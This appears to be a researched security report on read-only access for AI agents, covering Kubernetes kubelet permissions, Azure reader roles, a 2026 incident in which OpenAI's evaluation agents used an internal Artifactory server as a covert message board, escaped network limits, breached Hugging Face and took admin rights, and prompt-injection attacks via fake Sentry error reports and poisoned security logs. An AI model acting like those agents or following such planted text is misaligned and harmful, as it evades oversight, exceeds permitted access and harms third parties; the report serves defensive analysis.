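Helton has the better argument on consistency, since the maintainers accepted a double check for one route to a pod and rejected it for another. The maintainers have a stronger case on completeness, because `nodes/proxy` covers every kubelet address that lacks its own permission, and a check for known command addresses would miss any that its author forgot. Even with that check, the permission would give most monitoring tools far more data than they need.

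### Fine-grained kubelet authorization

The narrower permissions the security team had in mind are called fine-grained kubelet authorization. They were introduced as an option in version 1.32 and have been on by default since 1.33. Kubernetes (2026) announced in April that they were generally available in 1.36, and administrators can no longer switch them off. The table shows which resource an account needs `get` on to read each kind of data from a kubelet, and to run a command over WebSocket.

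| Request to the kubelet | Before | Now |
|---|---|---|
| Metrics | `nodes/metrics` | `nodes/metrics` |
| Statistics on resource use | `nodes/stats` | `nodes/stats` |
| The node's own logs | `nodes/log` | `nodes/log` |
| List of pods | `nodes/proxy` | `nodes/pods` or `nodes/proxy` |
| Health check | `nodes/proxy` | `nodes/healthz` or `nodes/proxy` |
| Kubelet settings | `nodes/proxy` | `nodes/configz` or `nodes/proxy` |
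| A container's logs | `nodes/proxy` | `nodes/proxy` |
| A command in a container | `nodes/proxy` | `nodes/proxy` |

Metrics already had their own permission, although the April announcement presents them as having required `nodes/proxy`. Nirmata (2026), a vendor of policy software, points out that metrics-server, a core Kubernetes component, uses `nodes/metrics`. A tool that collected only metrics never needed the broader permission, so at least some of the access Helton found was probably granted out of habit.

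The kubelet still has no narrower permission for container logs. A tool can instead read them through the API server, with `get` permission on `pods/log`, and the audit log can then record the request.

Kubernetes deliberately keeps the command addresses grouped under `nodes/proxy`. According to the Kubernetes proposal, separate permissions would be pointless because an attacker who can already run commands one way gains nothing from a second way. That justifies grouping the addresses, but it doesn't explain why `get` permission should be enough to use any of them.

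When an account requests a list of pods, the kubelet first checks with the API server whether the account has access to `nodes/pods`. If not, it checks for access to `nodes/proxy`. This fallback keeps older tools working after an upgrade, but an account that could run commands before the upgrade can still do so until an administrator removes `nodes/proxy` from its role. In April the maintainers said only that they might eventually deprecate the use of `nodes/proxy` for monitoring.

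Tool developers have started making the change. According to zwindler, Rook removed `nodes/proxy` from its roles in version 1.19.1. The chart for OpenTelemetry, a project for collecting monitoring data, now requests `nodes/pods` on clusters running Kubernetes 1.33 or later but still requests `nodes/proxy` on older ones.

Administrators can also use a policy tool to reject new roles that include `nodes/proxy`. zwindler recommends running such a rule in a reporting mode first, to find roles already in use before blocking them. A search for existing grants should include the wildcard `*`, because a role that covers every resource includes the permission without listing it.

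### GET is safe only by convention

The kubelet's translation of GET into `get` reflects a common belief that GET requests only read. RFC 9110, the HTTP standard reproduced in Varnish Cache's *rfc9110 Varnish source references*, classifies GET as a "safe" method, meaning one defined as "essentially read-only". This definition covers what the client requests and expects, and it explicitly allows the server to do other things as well. For example, most servers add a line to an access log after each request, and following a link in an advertisement often charges the advertiser.

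The distinction is meant to let automated programs, such as search-engine crawlers, fetch pages without causing harm, but it works only if website owners cooperate. Some publishing software puts actions in the web address, so that fetching a certain address deletes a page. The standard requires the owner to disable such an action for GET requests, because a crawler following every link could otherwise trigger it.

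HTTP has no mechanism for enforcing that rule. MDN's *Safe (HTTP Methods)* explains that the application has to implement safe behaviour, because the web server software cannot check what the application will do with a request. The method is even less informative with WebSocket, because the GET opens the connection and most of what matters happens afterwards.

Giving an agent a connector that forwards only GET requests relies on the same convention. The restriction stops ordinary changes to a well-designed service, much as a `SELECT` check stops an ordinary update but not a function with side effects. If the connector also supports WebSocket, the restriction would not stop the agent from sending commands to a kubelet. A simpler connector that only fetches and returns pages is preferable because it could not hold a WebSocket session open.

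### A reader role that returned a key

In Microsoft's cloud, Azure, a GET request that changed nothing returned a key that gives access to other networks. The general Reader role, one of more than 400 built into Azure, has the permission `*/read`, which covers every action whose name ends in "read". The role does not give access to the contents of stored files or of key vaults, where customers keep passwords and keys.

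Ariel Simon reports in Token Security's *Azure's Role Roulette* (2025) that ten roles with narrower names had the same permission. A holder of Log Analytics Reader, for example, could read the settings of every resource within the role's scope, although the role sounds suitable for an agent that searches logs. App Compliance Automation Reader contained only `*/read`, which made it identical to the general Reader role.

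Simon counted 9,618 actions under `*/read`. Some returned the source code and environment variables of scripts and web applications, where developers often leave credentials. Others showed who had access to what and which events the organisation was logging, information that would help an attacker avoid detection.

Microsoft did not intend read permissions to expose secrets. Simon found by experiment that Azure enforced this by letting read-only accounts send GET requests but not POST requests. When he requested a nonexistent address, a GET produced a "not found" error and a POST produced a permission error, which suggests that Azure refused the POST because of its method alone. Operations that return secrets therefore used POST, even when the caller had nothing to submit.

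One such operation used GET by mistake. It returned the pre-shared key for a VPN connection, a password that lets an organisation's office network join its network in Azure. Simon fetched the key with an account that had only the Log Analytics Reader role, then used the key to connect. The key would not always have been enough, because some gateways accept connections only from a registered internet address.

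By Simon's account, Microsoft rated the flaw "Important", paid him $7,500 and fixed it by requiring a separate permission to fetch the key. The new permission's name ends in "action", so `*/read` does not cover it. This is a better fix than changing the method to POST, because the requirement now appears in the permission itself. Microsoft considered the ten broad roles a low-severity issue and only added a sentence to their documentation.

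The VPN key was probably not the only case. Simon cites research by another company, Binary Security, which found that a Reader account could fetch keys and login tokens for Azure's API Management service and use them to take over the service.

### Testing a read role

Before assigning a read role, an administrator should list every operation it allows, what each operation changes and which credentials each one returns. Applied to the permissions discussed here, the list looks like this:

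| Permission | What it can change | Credentials it can return |
|---|---|---|
| `get` on `nodes/metrics` | Routine records only | Normally none |
| `get` on `pods/log` | Routine records only | Any that a program wrote to its log |
| `get` on `secrets` | Routine records only | The stored passwords and keys within the role's scope |
| `get` on `nodes/proxy` | Anything a command in a container can change | Any that a container can read |
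| Azure's `*/read`, before the repair | Routine records only | VPN keys, and any left in scripts or application settings |

An administrator can't fill in the table from the role's definition alone. To understand "get nodes/proxy", they had to look up which kubelet addresses the resource covered, and then learn that some of them accepted commands through GET. Testing helps if it covers every protocol the service accepts. An administrator who tried only a POST against the kubelet would have been refused and wrongly concluded that the role was read-only.

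Each credential in the last column adds to the list of operations. The VPN key, for example, gave access to whatever the connected networks allowed, possibly including systems that accept changes. The administrator therefore has to ask the same questions about every credential a role gives access to.

Nobody is likely to do this for 9,618 actions, particularly when `*/read` also covers any read action Microsoft adds later. Simon recommends custom roles that are limited to the relevant resources and contain only the permissions a task needs, which leaves a list short enough to check.

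The agent investigating the failed payments could have `get` and `list` on `pods`, and `get` on `pods/log`, limited to the part of the cluster that runs the payments service. The pod records would show whether Kubernetes had restarted a container because it ran out of memory, and the logs might show what the program was doing at the time. Both come from the API server, so the operator can block the agent's connections to kubelets in the network settings, as zwindler suggests for tools that don't need them. The agent could still find passwords that a developer had written into a pod's settings or a program had printed in its log, so the operator should check for these and replace any that turn up before giving the agent access.

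## A package registry: OpenAI's internal mirror in 2026

In the Kubernetes case, the kubelet allowed commands because it classed a request for an interactive session as a read. A package server can change what it stores even in response to an ordinary download. OpenAI gave its agents a package server so they could install software without internet access. In 2026 the agents used it to leave messages for one another, and later to reach the internet and break into another company's systems.

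### Mirrors and caching proxies

A package registry stores software packages under names and version numbers. PyPI, for the programming language Python, and npm, for JavaScript, are public registries. To get a charting library, for example, a programmer runs an installer with the library's name. The installer fetches the library's metadata, which lists its versions and the other packages each version depends on, and then downloads the files from the registry. One installation can require dozens of downloads, because those other packages usually have dependencies of their own.

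Many companies run their own server between their machines and the public package registries. Google Cloud, which sells such a service, says packages copied to a nearby server download faster and remain available if the public registry goes down. OpenAI also wanted its research machines to have less direct contact with the internet.

Such a server can be a fixed mirror or a caching proxy. An administrator fills a fixed mirror in advance, and a client that requests anything else gets an error. A caching proxy starts empty and fetches packages as clients request them. OpenAI used JFrog's Artifactory. JFrog's *How Remote Repositories Work* explains that when a developer first requests a package, Artifactory fetches it from the public registry and caches a copy, which it gives to the next developer who needs the package.

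People often use "mirror" for both fixed mirrors and proxies. OpenAI described Artifactory as one of its internal package mirrors, but JFrog's *Remote Repositories* states that a remote repository is a proxy, not a mirror. The distinction matters for read-only access because a client can make a proxy fetch something, which it cannot do with a fixed mirror.

### What a download changes

Suppose an agent requests version 3.2 of a charting library through a caching proxy, and nobody has requested that version before. The proxy has no copy, so it sends the name and version the agent supplied over the internet to the public registry. It saves the returned file to disk and passes a copy to the agent. The agent has only downloaded a file, but the proxy now stores a new file, and text chosen by the agent has left the company's network.

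A failed download can also change the proxy. If the public registry has no version 3.2, Artifactory by default stores the "not found" reply for 1,800 seconds and doesn't repeat the request during that time. An administrator can turn off local storage for most package types, so that Artifactory streams each file directly to the client. This prevents most changes to the cache, but every download still causes an outbound request.

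According to JFrog, the Read permission on an Artifactory proxy repository covers only files already in the cache, and fetching anything new requires a permission called Deploy/Cache. Sharif (2024), in *ARTIFACTORY*, a JFrog support article, gives the example of a user with only Read permission whose download fails. Despite its name, Deploy/Cache on a proxy repository only lets users make Artifactory fetch and store files from the public registry, JFrog explains. An administrator can therefore let agents install any public package without letting them upload their own files.

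A shared cache also reveals what its users have requested. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt studied OpenAI's agents at the company's offices for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two of the investigators work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They found that agents had noticed other users' requests in Artifactory's cache. Some agents then turned the cache into a covert channel using only read requests. They requested web pages with invented names, which Artifactory stored where other agents could read them.

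### Notes left with a shared credential

OpenAI trains and tests its models in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers. For many tasks, it turned off internet access and intended each agent to work alone. Some of these agents still had to install software, so OpenAI ran a copy of Artifactory, a package registry, on its own machines. It gave many of its research workloads (each a training or evaluation job and the agents it runs) the same credential to access it.

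According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August 2026, an agent first wrote a file to this server on 20 April. On 12 May, an agent needed a protein database file it could not reach. It reasoned that an agent in another sandbox might have the file, so it left a note on the server asking for a copy. Other agents found similar notes the next day and began adding their own, and the collection became a message board. By 17 June, agents were also exchanging messages on a second copy of Artifactory.

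The agents didn't need to exploit a vulnerability to do this, because the shared credential allowed them to write files. OpenAI calls it a "reader" credential in its table of events. JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) refers to an "upload credential left behind", apparently the same one. OpenAI does not list the credential's permissions. As with Azure's Reader role, an administrator could not have learned from the name alone what the credential allowed.

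OpenAI believes its training encouraged the behaviour. It trains models to divide work among several agents through an official collaboration tool, and some models seem to have collaborated even when they didn't have the tool. In one training run that contributed to the model mainly responsible for the later attack, OpenAI found that serious cases of unauthorised communication, such as passing data to other agents, increased sharply as training went on. The account of April and May comes from OpenAI alone, since the independent investigation covered only 26 June to 13 July.

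### From the message board to the internet

From 26 May, agents also exploited vulnerabilities in Artifactory and other software to get past restrictions on their network access and permissions. This failure was separate from the message board, although the agents used the board to share what they found.

An internal OpenAI team noticed the message board and the forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected unusual network activity, and responders traced it to agents using Artifactory as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the evaluation. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* counts both episodes among the warnings OpenAI missed. According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the next incident didn't know about the board or understand its significance.

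That incident began late on 4 July, when heavy traffic from the agents made Artifactory unavailable. The next day, responders found an unauthorised user account and other signs that someone had gained administrator rights. They took the server offline. Over 5 and 6 July, OpenAI started using a rebuilt server, removed the shared credential from new workloads, blocked the part of Artifactory with the known flaw and restricted the types of request agents could send. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the erasure of the message board as a side effect of the rebuild. Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July.

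On 6 July, the rebuilt server rejected three attempts to reach outside addresses. But Artifactory still had its own internet connection, and agents regained internet access early on 8 July, less than 47 hours after the rebuilt server came online.

The message board returned the same day. Artifactory still let clients create directories without credentials, so agents put their messages in the directory names. Most agents used a board in the cache of a proxy repository. According to JFrog's documentation, users cannot upload packages to such a repository, but agents could still create empty directories with long names.

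Most of the agents were working on ExploitGym, an evaluation of whether a model can use a particular vulnerability to attack a program. Some of its tasks may be impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from those 198. An agent with a large budget and no legitimate solution had time to look for other ways to pass.

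Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 90% ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, without its usual safeguards. The investigators had six days on site and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the records. They warn that it made errors and might have misled them. The totals are probably more reliable than the conclusions about the agents' motives, because they come largely from searching the server's contents and the agents' transcripts for fixed patterns of text.

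### Damage at Hugging Face and inside OpenAI

Hugging Face runs a website where people publish AI models and datasets. On 10 July, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face user credentials that someone had exposed in a public dataset and posted them on the board. Over the next three days, agents used these credentials and flaws in Hugging Face's software to run their own commands on 41 of its production dataset workers. They also gained administrator-level access to one of its Kubernetes clusters and downloaded four private code repositories. The investigators estimated that about 700 agents took part.

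OpenAI's technical report attributes the attack to agents looking for solutions to their tasks, but Wijk and colleagues think most of the agents wanted to learn how ExploitGym's scoring worked. The agents already knew how to produce the correct answers by cheating, but they believed the scoring program would check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's version didn't check this, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

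Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. Its investigators used a model to read the attack logs. OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own agents on 20 July and announced this the next day. OpenAI first named Artifactory publicly in late July, according to Fortune (2026).

The agents also attacked the servers that ran their own evaluations. On 9 July, they began trying to replace a trusted container image (the packaged files from which a container starts) in Artifactory's cache with their own. They succeeded, although OpenAI found no evidence that another workload used the replacement. On 19 July, agents gained administrator access to a research cluster and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool.

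OpenAI investigated after an alert that day about unusual activity by accounts linked to Artifactory. Its responders disabled 311 Artifactory repositories that agents had used for messages and deleted 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. OpenAI reports that the activity did not affect its customers' data or its products.

### Four missing guarantees

A credential without write rights would have prevented the notes that agents left in May. In Artifactory, granting Deploy/Cache permission only on the proxy repositories allows installations but not uploads. Removing a credential is not enough if the server also accepts anonymous writes. After OpenAI's repair in July, agents that had lost the credential could still create new directories as anonymous clients.

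JFrog's *Allow Anonymous Access* advises against letting anonymous clients use the server at all. If they need access, JFrog recommends making it read-only and limiting it to selected repositories. Since version 7.84.3, it has excluded anonymous clients from two broad default permissions. OpenAI has not published the version or settings it used. An administrator can check that a package server is read-only by trying to upload a file and create a directory, both with each credential and without one. The server should refuse every attempt.

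Giving each workload its own identity would have made writing easier to notice and stop, though it would not have prevented it. A server can't tell from a shared credential which workload made a request. With separate credentials, the access log could have shown one workload reading files that another had written, even though OpenAI intended them to be isolated. Responders could also have disabled a single workload, or limited its traffic before it caused an outage. Wijk and colleagues had to match messages with the agents' transcripts to identify who had written them.

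Artifactory also kept one store for all the agents. Even if every agent had its own read-only credential, a shared cache would let each see what the others had requested. A separate cache for each workload would prevent this, as would a store that no request from a sandbox can change.

Files that remain after a workload ends are another problem. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found that a part of the cache anyone could read still held material from an earlier compromise, and they used that material to regain administrator rights. Erasing the cache between evaluations would have removed it, but would have meant downloading many packages again.

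The most harm came from the lack of a guarantee that the sandboxes had no outbound route. OpenAI blocked direct internet access from the sandboxes, but they could contact Artifactory, which could contact the internet. OpenAI had connected Artifactory only to download packages. Agents that got past Artifactory's own checks could reach unrelated websites, so apparently no independent control enforced that limit.

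A firewall outside Artifactory could have allowed connections only to the public registries, and it would have kept working after the agents took control of the server. The administrator would have had to choose the permitted sites carefully, since many registries let anyone publish. Artifactory supports Hugging Face as a package source.

JFrog instead concludes from the incident that the speed of repair is now the most important factor in security, and reports that OpenAI had a fully patched system less than two days after the first security event. But no patch would have removed the message board in May, because the agents were using permissions they had. The quick repair in July also didn't fix vulnerabilities that nobody had yet reported to JFrog. Blocking every outbound route would have protected Hugging Face even if Artifactory still had flaws. JFrog also advises assuming that agents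 will find and use any resource they can reach. This advice is more useful here because it applies to permissions as well as flaws.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI blocked the research environment's access to Artifactory after discovering the attack and then removed the server from that environment. It now requires high-risk or untrusted code from models to run in sandboxes based on virtual machines. Network controls in both the sandbox and the surrounding cluster limit what each sandbox can contact. OpenAI also prohibits high-risk workloads from reaching the internet, directly or through another service, but lets them use a cached internet service for specific purposes.

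OpenAI has also extended its monitoring of agents' reasoning and actions. It says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That estimate is probably optimistic, because OpenAI improved the monitoring using what it learned from this incident.

In its published plans, OpenAI does not explain how agents now install packages, or whether the remaining services give each workload its own identity, deny it write access or keep its files separate. OpenAI writes that it is isolating, restricting or replacing these services, but does not say which measure applies to which service. An isolated service may still let its users write to shared storage.

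The cached internet service is similar to a caching proxy, so an outsider would need to know what it does when a page isn't in the cache. OpenAI allows the service to fetch live pages for some lower-risk workloads after individual review. For high-risk workloads, OpenAI mentions only cached access, which suggests that these workloads cannot cause a live fetch. It doesn't explain who chooses the pages in the cache. On 26 August, OpenAI was still developing some of the controls, including a tool for quickly stopping evaluations across the company.

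### Four ways to supply packages

An operator who wants agents to install software can use a caching proxy, restrict the proxy to approved packages, fill a mirror in advance, or build the packages into the image from which each sandbox starts. The table compares these designs, assuming that they work as intended and that agents aren't permitted to upload files.

| Design | Can a download change shared storage? | Can a download cause an outbound request? | Freshness | Upkeep |
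|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caching proxy | Yes | Yes, for any package name | New releases appear after the next metadata check | Patches and removal of old files |
| Proxy with an allowlist | Yes, for approved names | Yes, for approved names | The same, for approved packages | Approving packages and their dependencies |
| Pre-filled mirror | No, apart from routine logs | No | As of the last transfer | Selecting, checking and transferring packages |
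| Packages built into the sandbox image | No | No | As of the last build | Rebuilding images and restarting sandboxes |

Suppose the charting library's developers release a security fix. An agent using a caching proxy can install it once the proxy refreshes its metadata, which happens at an interval the administrator sets. If the interval is zero, Artifactory can check for updates on every request. With a mirror or a sandbox image, the agent continues to receive the vulnerable version until somebody updates the mirror or image. This delay can also be useful, because a malicious release may be discovered before the next update.

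In Artifactory, an administrator can create an allowlist of patterns for the packages clients may request. The default pattern includes everything, so the list has no effect until somebody changes it. A precise list prevents agents from sending invented package names to the public registry, but a pattern covering everything from one publisher still accepts invented names under that publisher. The patterns also don't apply to administrators, so they would not have restricted agents that had gained administrator rights. An operator who chooses this design therefore also needs the external firewall.

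Artifactory can also serve as a pre-filled mirror. Its "Offline" setting makes it return only packages it has already stored, so agents need only Read permission. An intruder with administrator rights could presumably turn this setting off, so the operator should also disconnect the server from the internet.

Zohar and Yitzhak describe a stricter arrangement for banks and military sites, in which one server downloads packages and another serves them on the internal network. Packages move from the first to the second on a physical device or through a one-way connection. Someone must work out which packages the internal users will need, including dependencies, and repeat the transfer whenever they need a newer version. If the internal server had a flaw that let agents write to it, they could still exchange messages through it, but the server could not pass those messages to the internet.

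Building packages into the sandbox image removes the need for a shared package server. Each sandbox starts with its own copy, so an agent that alters a package changes only that copy, which disappears with the sandbox. The images take up more space, and a small change to one library means building and testing a new image. The images also have to come from a store that agents cannot write to, because an agent that replaced a trusted image there, as happened in Artifactory's cache, could affect every sandbox that used it. The operator can guard against this by identifying each image by a checksum of its contents as well as its name.

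An agent with a fixed set of packages will sometimes lack the one it needs. In OpenAI's case, missing files and impossible tasks led agents to search for other ways to succeed. The operator should therefore give agents an accepted way to stop and report that a package is missing. OpenAI is now training its models to identify broken tasks, ask for clarification or stop safely.

For cybersecurity evaluations, installing packages in the image is the best choice, since the agents are looking for flaws in software and a package server would give them more software to attack. The evaluators usually know what each task requires, so they can prepare the image in advance. A coding assistant that works on many projects needs a wider range of packages. A mirror refreshed every night would cover most of them, and a person could approve requests for the rest.

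## Error reports and security logs: reading text that outsiders wrote

Text in a log can change what an agent does next, even if the agent has read-only access. Much of this text comes from people outside the organisation, including customers, website visitors and attackers. Companies still want models to read their logs because finding the cause of a fault can take engineers hours and doesn't require permission to change anything.

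### How well models diagnose faults

Telemetry is data that running software produces about itself. It includes logs, which record events; metrics, which are repeated measurements such as memory use; and traces, which follow one request from service to service. An agent investigating the failed payments could use metrics to find when the failures began, traces to find which service the requests were waiting for, and that service's log to find the error.

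Microsoft's *OpenRCA* (2025) tests this work on 335 failures from three business software systems, with more than 68 GB of telemetry. For each failure, the model must identify the root cause, the fault that set off the others. *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (2026) notes that the benchmark uses a fixed list of reasons and accepts a start time within a margin of error. According to LLM Stats' *OpenRCA*, a model earns a point only if every part of its answer is right, so naming the right component with the wrong reason earns nothing.

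In January 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 11.34% of the cases with an agent program that let it search the data by writing Python. LLM Stats lists only one model, Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, with a score of 34.9%. Part of the gain may come from a different agent program. In *ITBench-AA* (2026), a benchmark from Artificial Analysis and IBM launched in May, models diagnose Kubernetes incidents by reading logs and tracing dependencies. The leading models at the time scored below 50%.

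Some of these failures come from flaws in the benchmark. Traversal's *OpenRCA Isn’t Root Cause Analysis*, a vendor's critique, reports that in several OpenRCA cases nobody could reliably work out the listed cause from the telemetry supplied. But models also get some answers right by guessing, which gives an engineer little to check. Fang, Yang and colleagues built a successor, OpenRCA 2.0, with 500 cases. They knew which fault they had introduced in each case, so they could follow its effects forward and record each step between the cause and the symptom. According to *DataTrace* (2026), which applies a similar method to data systems, OpenRCA 2.0 showed that many correct answers had no grounding in the evidence.

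A method's overall score is also of little use in predicting how well it will work on any one company's software. Hu, Liu and Fu (2026), in *Pooled Leaderboards Hide System-Specific Winners*, audited three families of benchmarks covering 11 subsystems and concluded that the method with the best combined score is not always the best for a particular system. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (2026) ran six models through 48,000 simulated failures and sorted their mistakes into 16 common types, some of which predicted whether the final answer would be right.

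*EviRCA* (2026) reports that letting a model search raw telemetry freely is expensive and gives unstable results. It instead uses a fixed program to detect anomalies and extract the evidence, so the model only has to reason about the extract. This also improves security, because an ordinary program doesn't follow instructions written in a log.

Even with these weaknesses, diagnosis is among the better-tested uses of agents in operating computer systems. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research up to August 2026, found comparatively strong evidence for agents that read and diagnose, and much less for agents that change settings or carry out repairs.

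Hugging Face used a model this way after OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026. Its investigators analysed more than 17,000 recorded events with an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. A person spending ten seconds on each event would need about 47 hours to read them all. An organisation can run an open-weight model on its own machines, so it doesn't have to send the logs, or any credentials in them, to another company. But the model still has to read logs that the attacker partly wrote.

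### How a stranger's words enter a log

When someone requests a web page, the server typically records the time, the visitor's network address, the page requested and the "user agent", a line of text a browser uses to identify itself. The server determines the time and network address itself, but the visitor's software supplies the other two and can put almost any text in them. A log may also record the username from a failed login, even if no such user exists.

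Manivannan and Alharthi (2026), in *Agentic Cloud Decoys*, describe cloud logs as partly written by the adversary. They built an agent that investigates anyone who accesses a decoy, a storage area on Amazon's cloud that no legitimate user has a reason to open. Intruders choose the names of the files they request or create, and the cloud provider records those names verbatim in its logs. An intruder who suspects a decoy can therefore put instructions to the investigating agent in a file name.

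Protecting the log from alteration doesn't solve this, because the entry accurately records what the attacker sent, and human investigators need the exact text. The service under attack writes the entry, so the attacker doesn't need access to the log. One request can carry both the attack and a message to the model that will later examine the log.

### Fake error reports in Sentry

Sentry is a service that collects error reports from applications. Many of these errors occur in web pages running on visitors' computers, so the visitor's browser has to send the report. It does this with a key that the developer places in the page's code, where anyone can find it. Sentry designed the key to be public, and it lets its holder submit error reports but not read them.

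Developers also connect Sentry to coding agents, so that an agent can look up an error and correct the code that caused it. Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026), published on 9 June, shows what can happen when such an agent can also run commands. The permissions in this arrangement are:

| | Sentry's error reports | Developer's computer |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone on the internet | write | none |
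| Coding agent | read | run commands |

An outsider submits a fake error report containing a false "resolution", formatted to look the same as Sentry's own guidance when Sentry's connector returns the report to the agent. When the developer later asks the agent to fix the unresolved errors, the agent retrieves the report, mistakes the planted text for Sentry's guidance, and uses its command tool to install and run a software package that the outsider chose.

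The package runs with the developer's own rights, so it can collect cloud keys, code-hosting tokens and the addresses of private repositories and send them to the outsider. The connector only retrieves reports, and the access matrix permits every step, as in the earlier incident log example. Infosecurity Magazine's *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* adds that agents ran the code even when they had been instructed to ignore untrusted data.

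A connector with no write operations would leave the same gap. Redpanda's *Agentic Data Plane* documents such a connector for Sentry. The connector follows the rule of least privilege by requesting only read permissions and acting with the individual user's rights. But it forwards each error report's tags unchanged, and those tags can contain values that a visitor supplied.

Like Sentry, Cloudflare and Datadog have public keys of this kind, according to TechSpective's (2026) introduction to an interview with Tenet's chief executive, Barak Sternberg.

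### What Tenet's figures measure

Tenet found 2,388 organisations with valid public keys that would accept a fake report, so an outsider could send text to any of them. The count does not show how many had connected an agent to Sentry, or how many of those agents could run commands.

Tenet also reports that more than 100 agents acted on its planted errors in "controlled testing". The targets were real organisations, ranging from independent developers to a Fortune 500 company. Hackread's *Agentjacking* describes the code that ran there as controlled validation code, so "controlled" seems to refer to the code rather than a laboratory setting.

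The remaining figure, a success rate of 85%, is harder to interpret. Infosecurity Magazine gives it as the rate across popular agents, including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex, but doesn't report how many attempts Tenet made. Callahan (2026), in *Agentjacking*, gives it for Claude Code alone. The figure is probably the share of trials in which an agent that read the planted report then ran the code. It can't be the share of exposed organisations whose agents ran the code, because 85% of 2,388 is about 2,030, roughly twenty times the number of agents Tenet mentions. Without the number of trials and the agents' settings, nobody can use the figure to estimate the risk to a particular company.

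Tenet has a commercial interest in the result. Its business is detecting and stopping dangerous behaviour by agents, according to SecurityWeek's *Tenet Security Emerges From Stealth With $6 Million Seed Funding*. SiliconANGLE's *Ex-Cisco researchers launch Tenet Security to lock down rogue AI agents* (2026) reports that Tenet launched its product on 17 June, eight days after publishing the study. The product simulates an agent's likely next steps and blocks risky ones.

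An agent without a command tool could not have run the package, and a machine without credentials would have had much less to steal. Tenet's conclusion that the only place left to catch the attack is "at the agent's runtime", where its product works, is therefore too strong. The basic finding doesn't depend on this sales argument, since each step of the attack follows from how Sentry and coding agents are meant to work. CPO Magazine's *Over 100 AI Coding Agents Taken Over Via New “Agentjacking” Attack* reports that it is unclear whether criminals have used the method.

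### Sentry's reply

Tenet informed Sentry on 3 June. According to The Next Web's *Agentjacking*, Sentry acknowledged the problem but declined to fix its root cause, calling it "technically not defensible". Sentry added a filter that blocks one particular string of text. This account of Sentry's reply seems to come from Tenet.

Sentry has a reasonable case that it can't reliably tell real crash reports from forged ones. Each report comes from a visitor's browser, and the visitor can make it send anything. A secret key wouldn't help, because every visitor's browser would need a copy.

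Sentry has a weaker defense of how the connector presents the reports. The connector could show an outsider's text as a plain quotation, without formatting, and use the layout of official guidance only for text that Sentry wrote. Agents might still follow some planted instructions, but they would have one less reason to mistake them for Sentry's advice. The filter offers less protection, because an outsider can reword the text to get past it.

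### Wrong labels and summaries from a model without tools

Taking away the command tool prevents a planted instruction from running code, but the instruction can still lead the model to give a false answer. Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, tested this in May with a model that had no tools and acted as an assistant in a security operations centre, where analysts examine records of possible attacks.

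The researchers used gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, and generated artificial logs in the format of two public security datasets. Each test had 200 log entries, 120 of which recorded attacks such as password guessing or attempts to inject commands into a database. The researchers planted a message in one attacker-controlled field of each of these 120 entries and left the 80 harmless entries unchanged.

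The model had to summarise each entry, recommend a response to it, or label it as benign, suspicious or malicious. Pandey and Bhujang counted an attack as successful if the model left the attack out of a summary or played it down, recommended doing nothing, or labelled a malicious entry benign.

Two of the four kinds of planted message almost always failed. Direct commands to ignore its instructions never changed the model's labels, though they affected up to 15% of summaries. Instructions disguised as encoded data failed in every test. Those entries also contained real attacks, so the model seems to have detected attacks well when the planted text didn't affect it.

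The other two worked often. One falsely claimed that someone in authority, such as a security administrator, had approved the entry. The other imitated the structure around the log, with a false end marker followed by a verdict. Pandey and Bhujang tried both against a plain prompt and three defences:

- Labelled fields: the prompt puts each value between tags and tells the model that values are untrusted data.
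- Keyword filter: labelled fields, plus a program that replaces suspicious phrases before the model reads the entry.
- Fixed answers: labelled fields, plus a program that limits the output to a few prepared labels or sentences.

The table shows how often each message succeeded.

| Task and planted message | Plain prompt | Labelled fields | Keyword filter | Fixed answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label, false authority | 68% | 15% | 22% | 33% |
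| Label, false structure | 17% | 17% | 22% | 16% |
| Summary, false authority | 49% | 44% | 35% | 24% |
| Summary, false structure | 96% | 75% | 27% | 38% |
| Recommendation, false authority | 34% | 11% | 21% | 20% |
| Recommendation, false structure | 39% | 37% | 8% | 10% |

Summaries were the easiest to corrupt because the model had to select what to mention. In the test with a 96% success rate, it almost always omitted the attack or described it mildly rather than explicitly calling it benign, so a program that searched the summaries for "benign" would have missed nearly all of these failures.

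Across all four kinds of message, the average success rate fell from 26.6% with the plain prompt to 11.8% with fixed answers, but two of the four hardly ever worked. For the other two, shown in the table, the average fell from about 50% to between 22% and 24% with either the keyword filter or fixed answers. An attacker would presumably choose a message that works, so these higher averages are a better guide to the remaining risk.

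The differences between the defences are less certain. Each rate has a margin of error of about seven to nine percentage points, so 15% and 22% may not really differ, though the rise from 15% to 33% is larger. Limiting the model's possible answers can't stop a false claim of authority from influencing it, because the model reads the claim before it chooses one.

The experiment covers one old, small model and artificial logs, and its rates may not apply to current models. Pandey and Bhujang also wrote a simulated analyst based on earlier research. For labels under the plain prompt, direct orders to ignore instructions succeeded 92% of the time in the simulation, but they never worked on the real model. An organisation therefore has to test the model it uses, and repeat the test when it changes the model or the prompt. Tenet's tests show that newer agents are also vulnerable, though those agents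 were doing a different task.

### Marking provenance and separating fields

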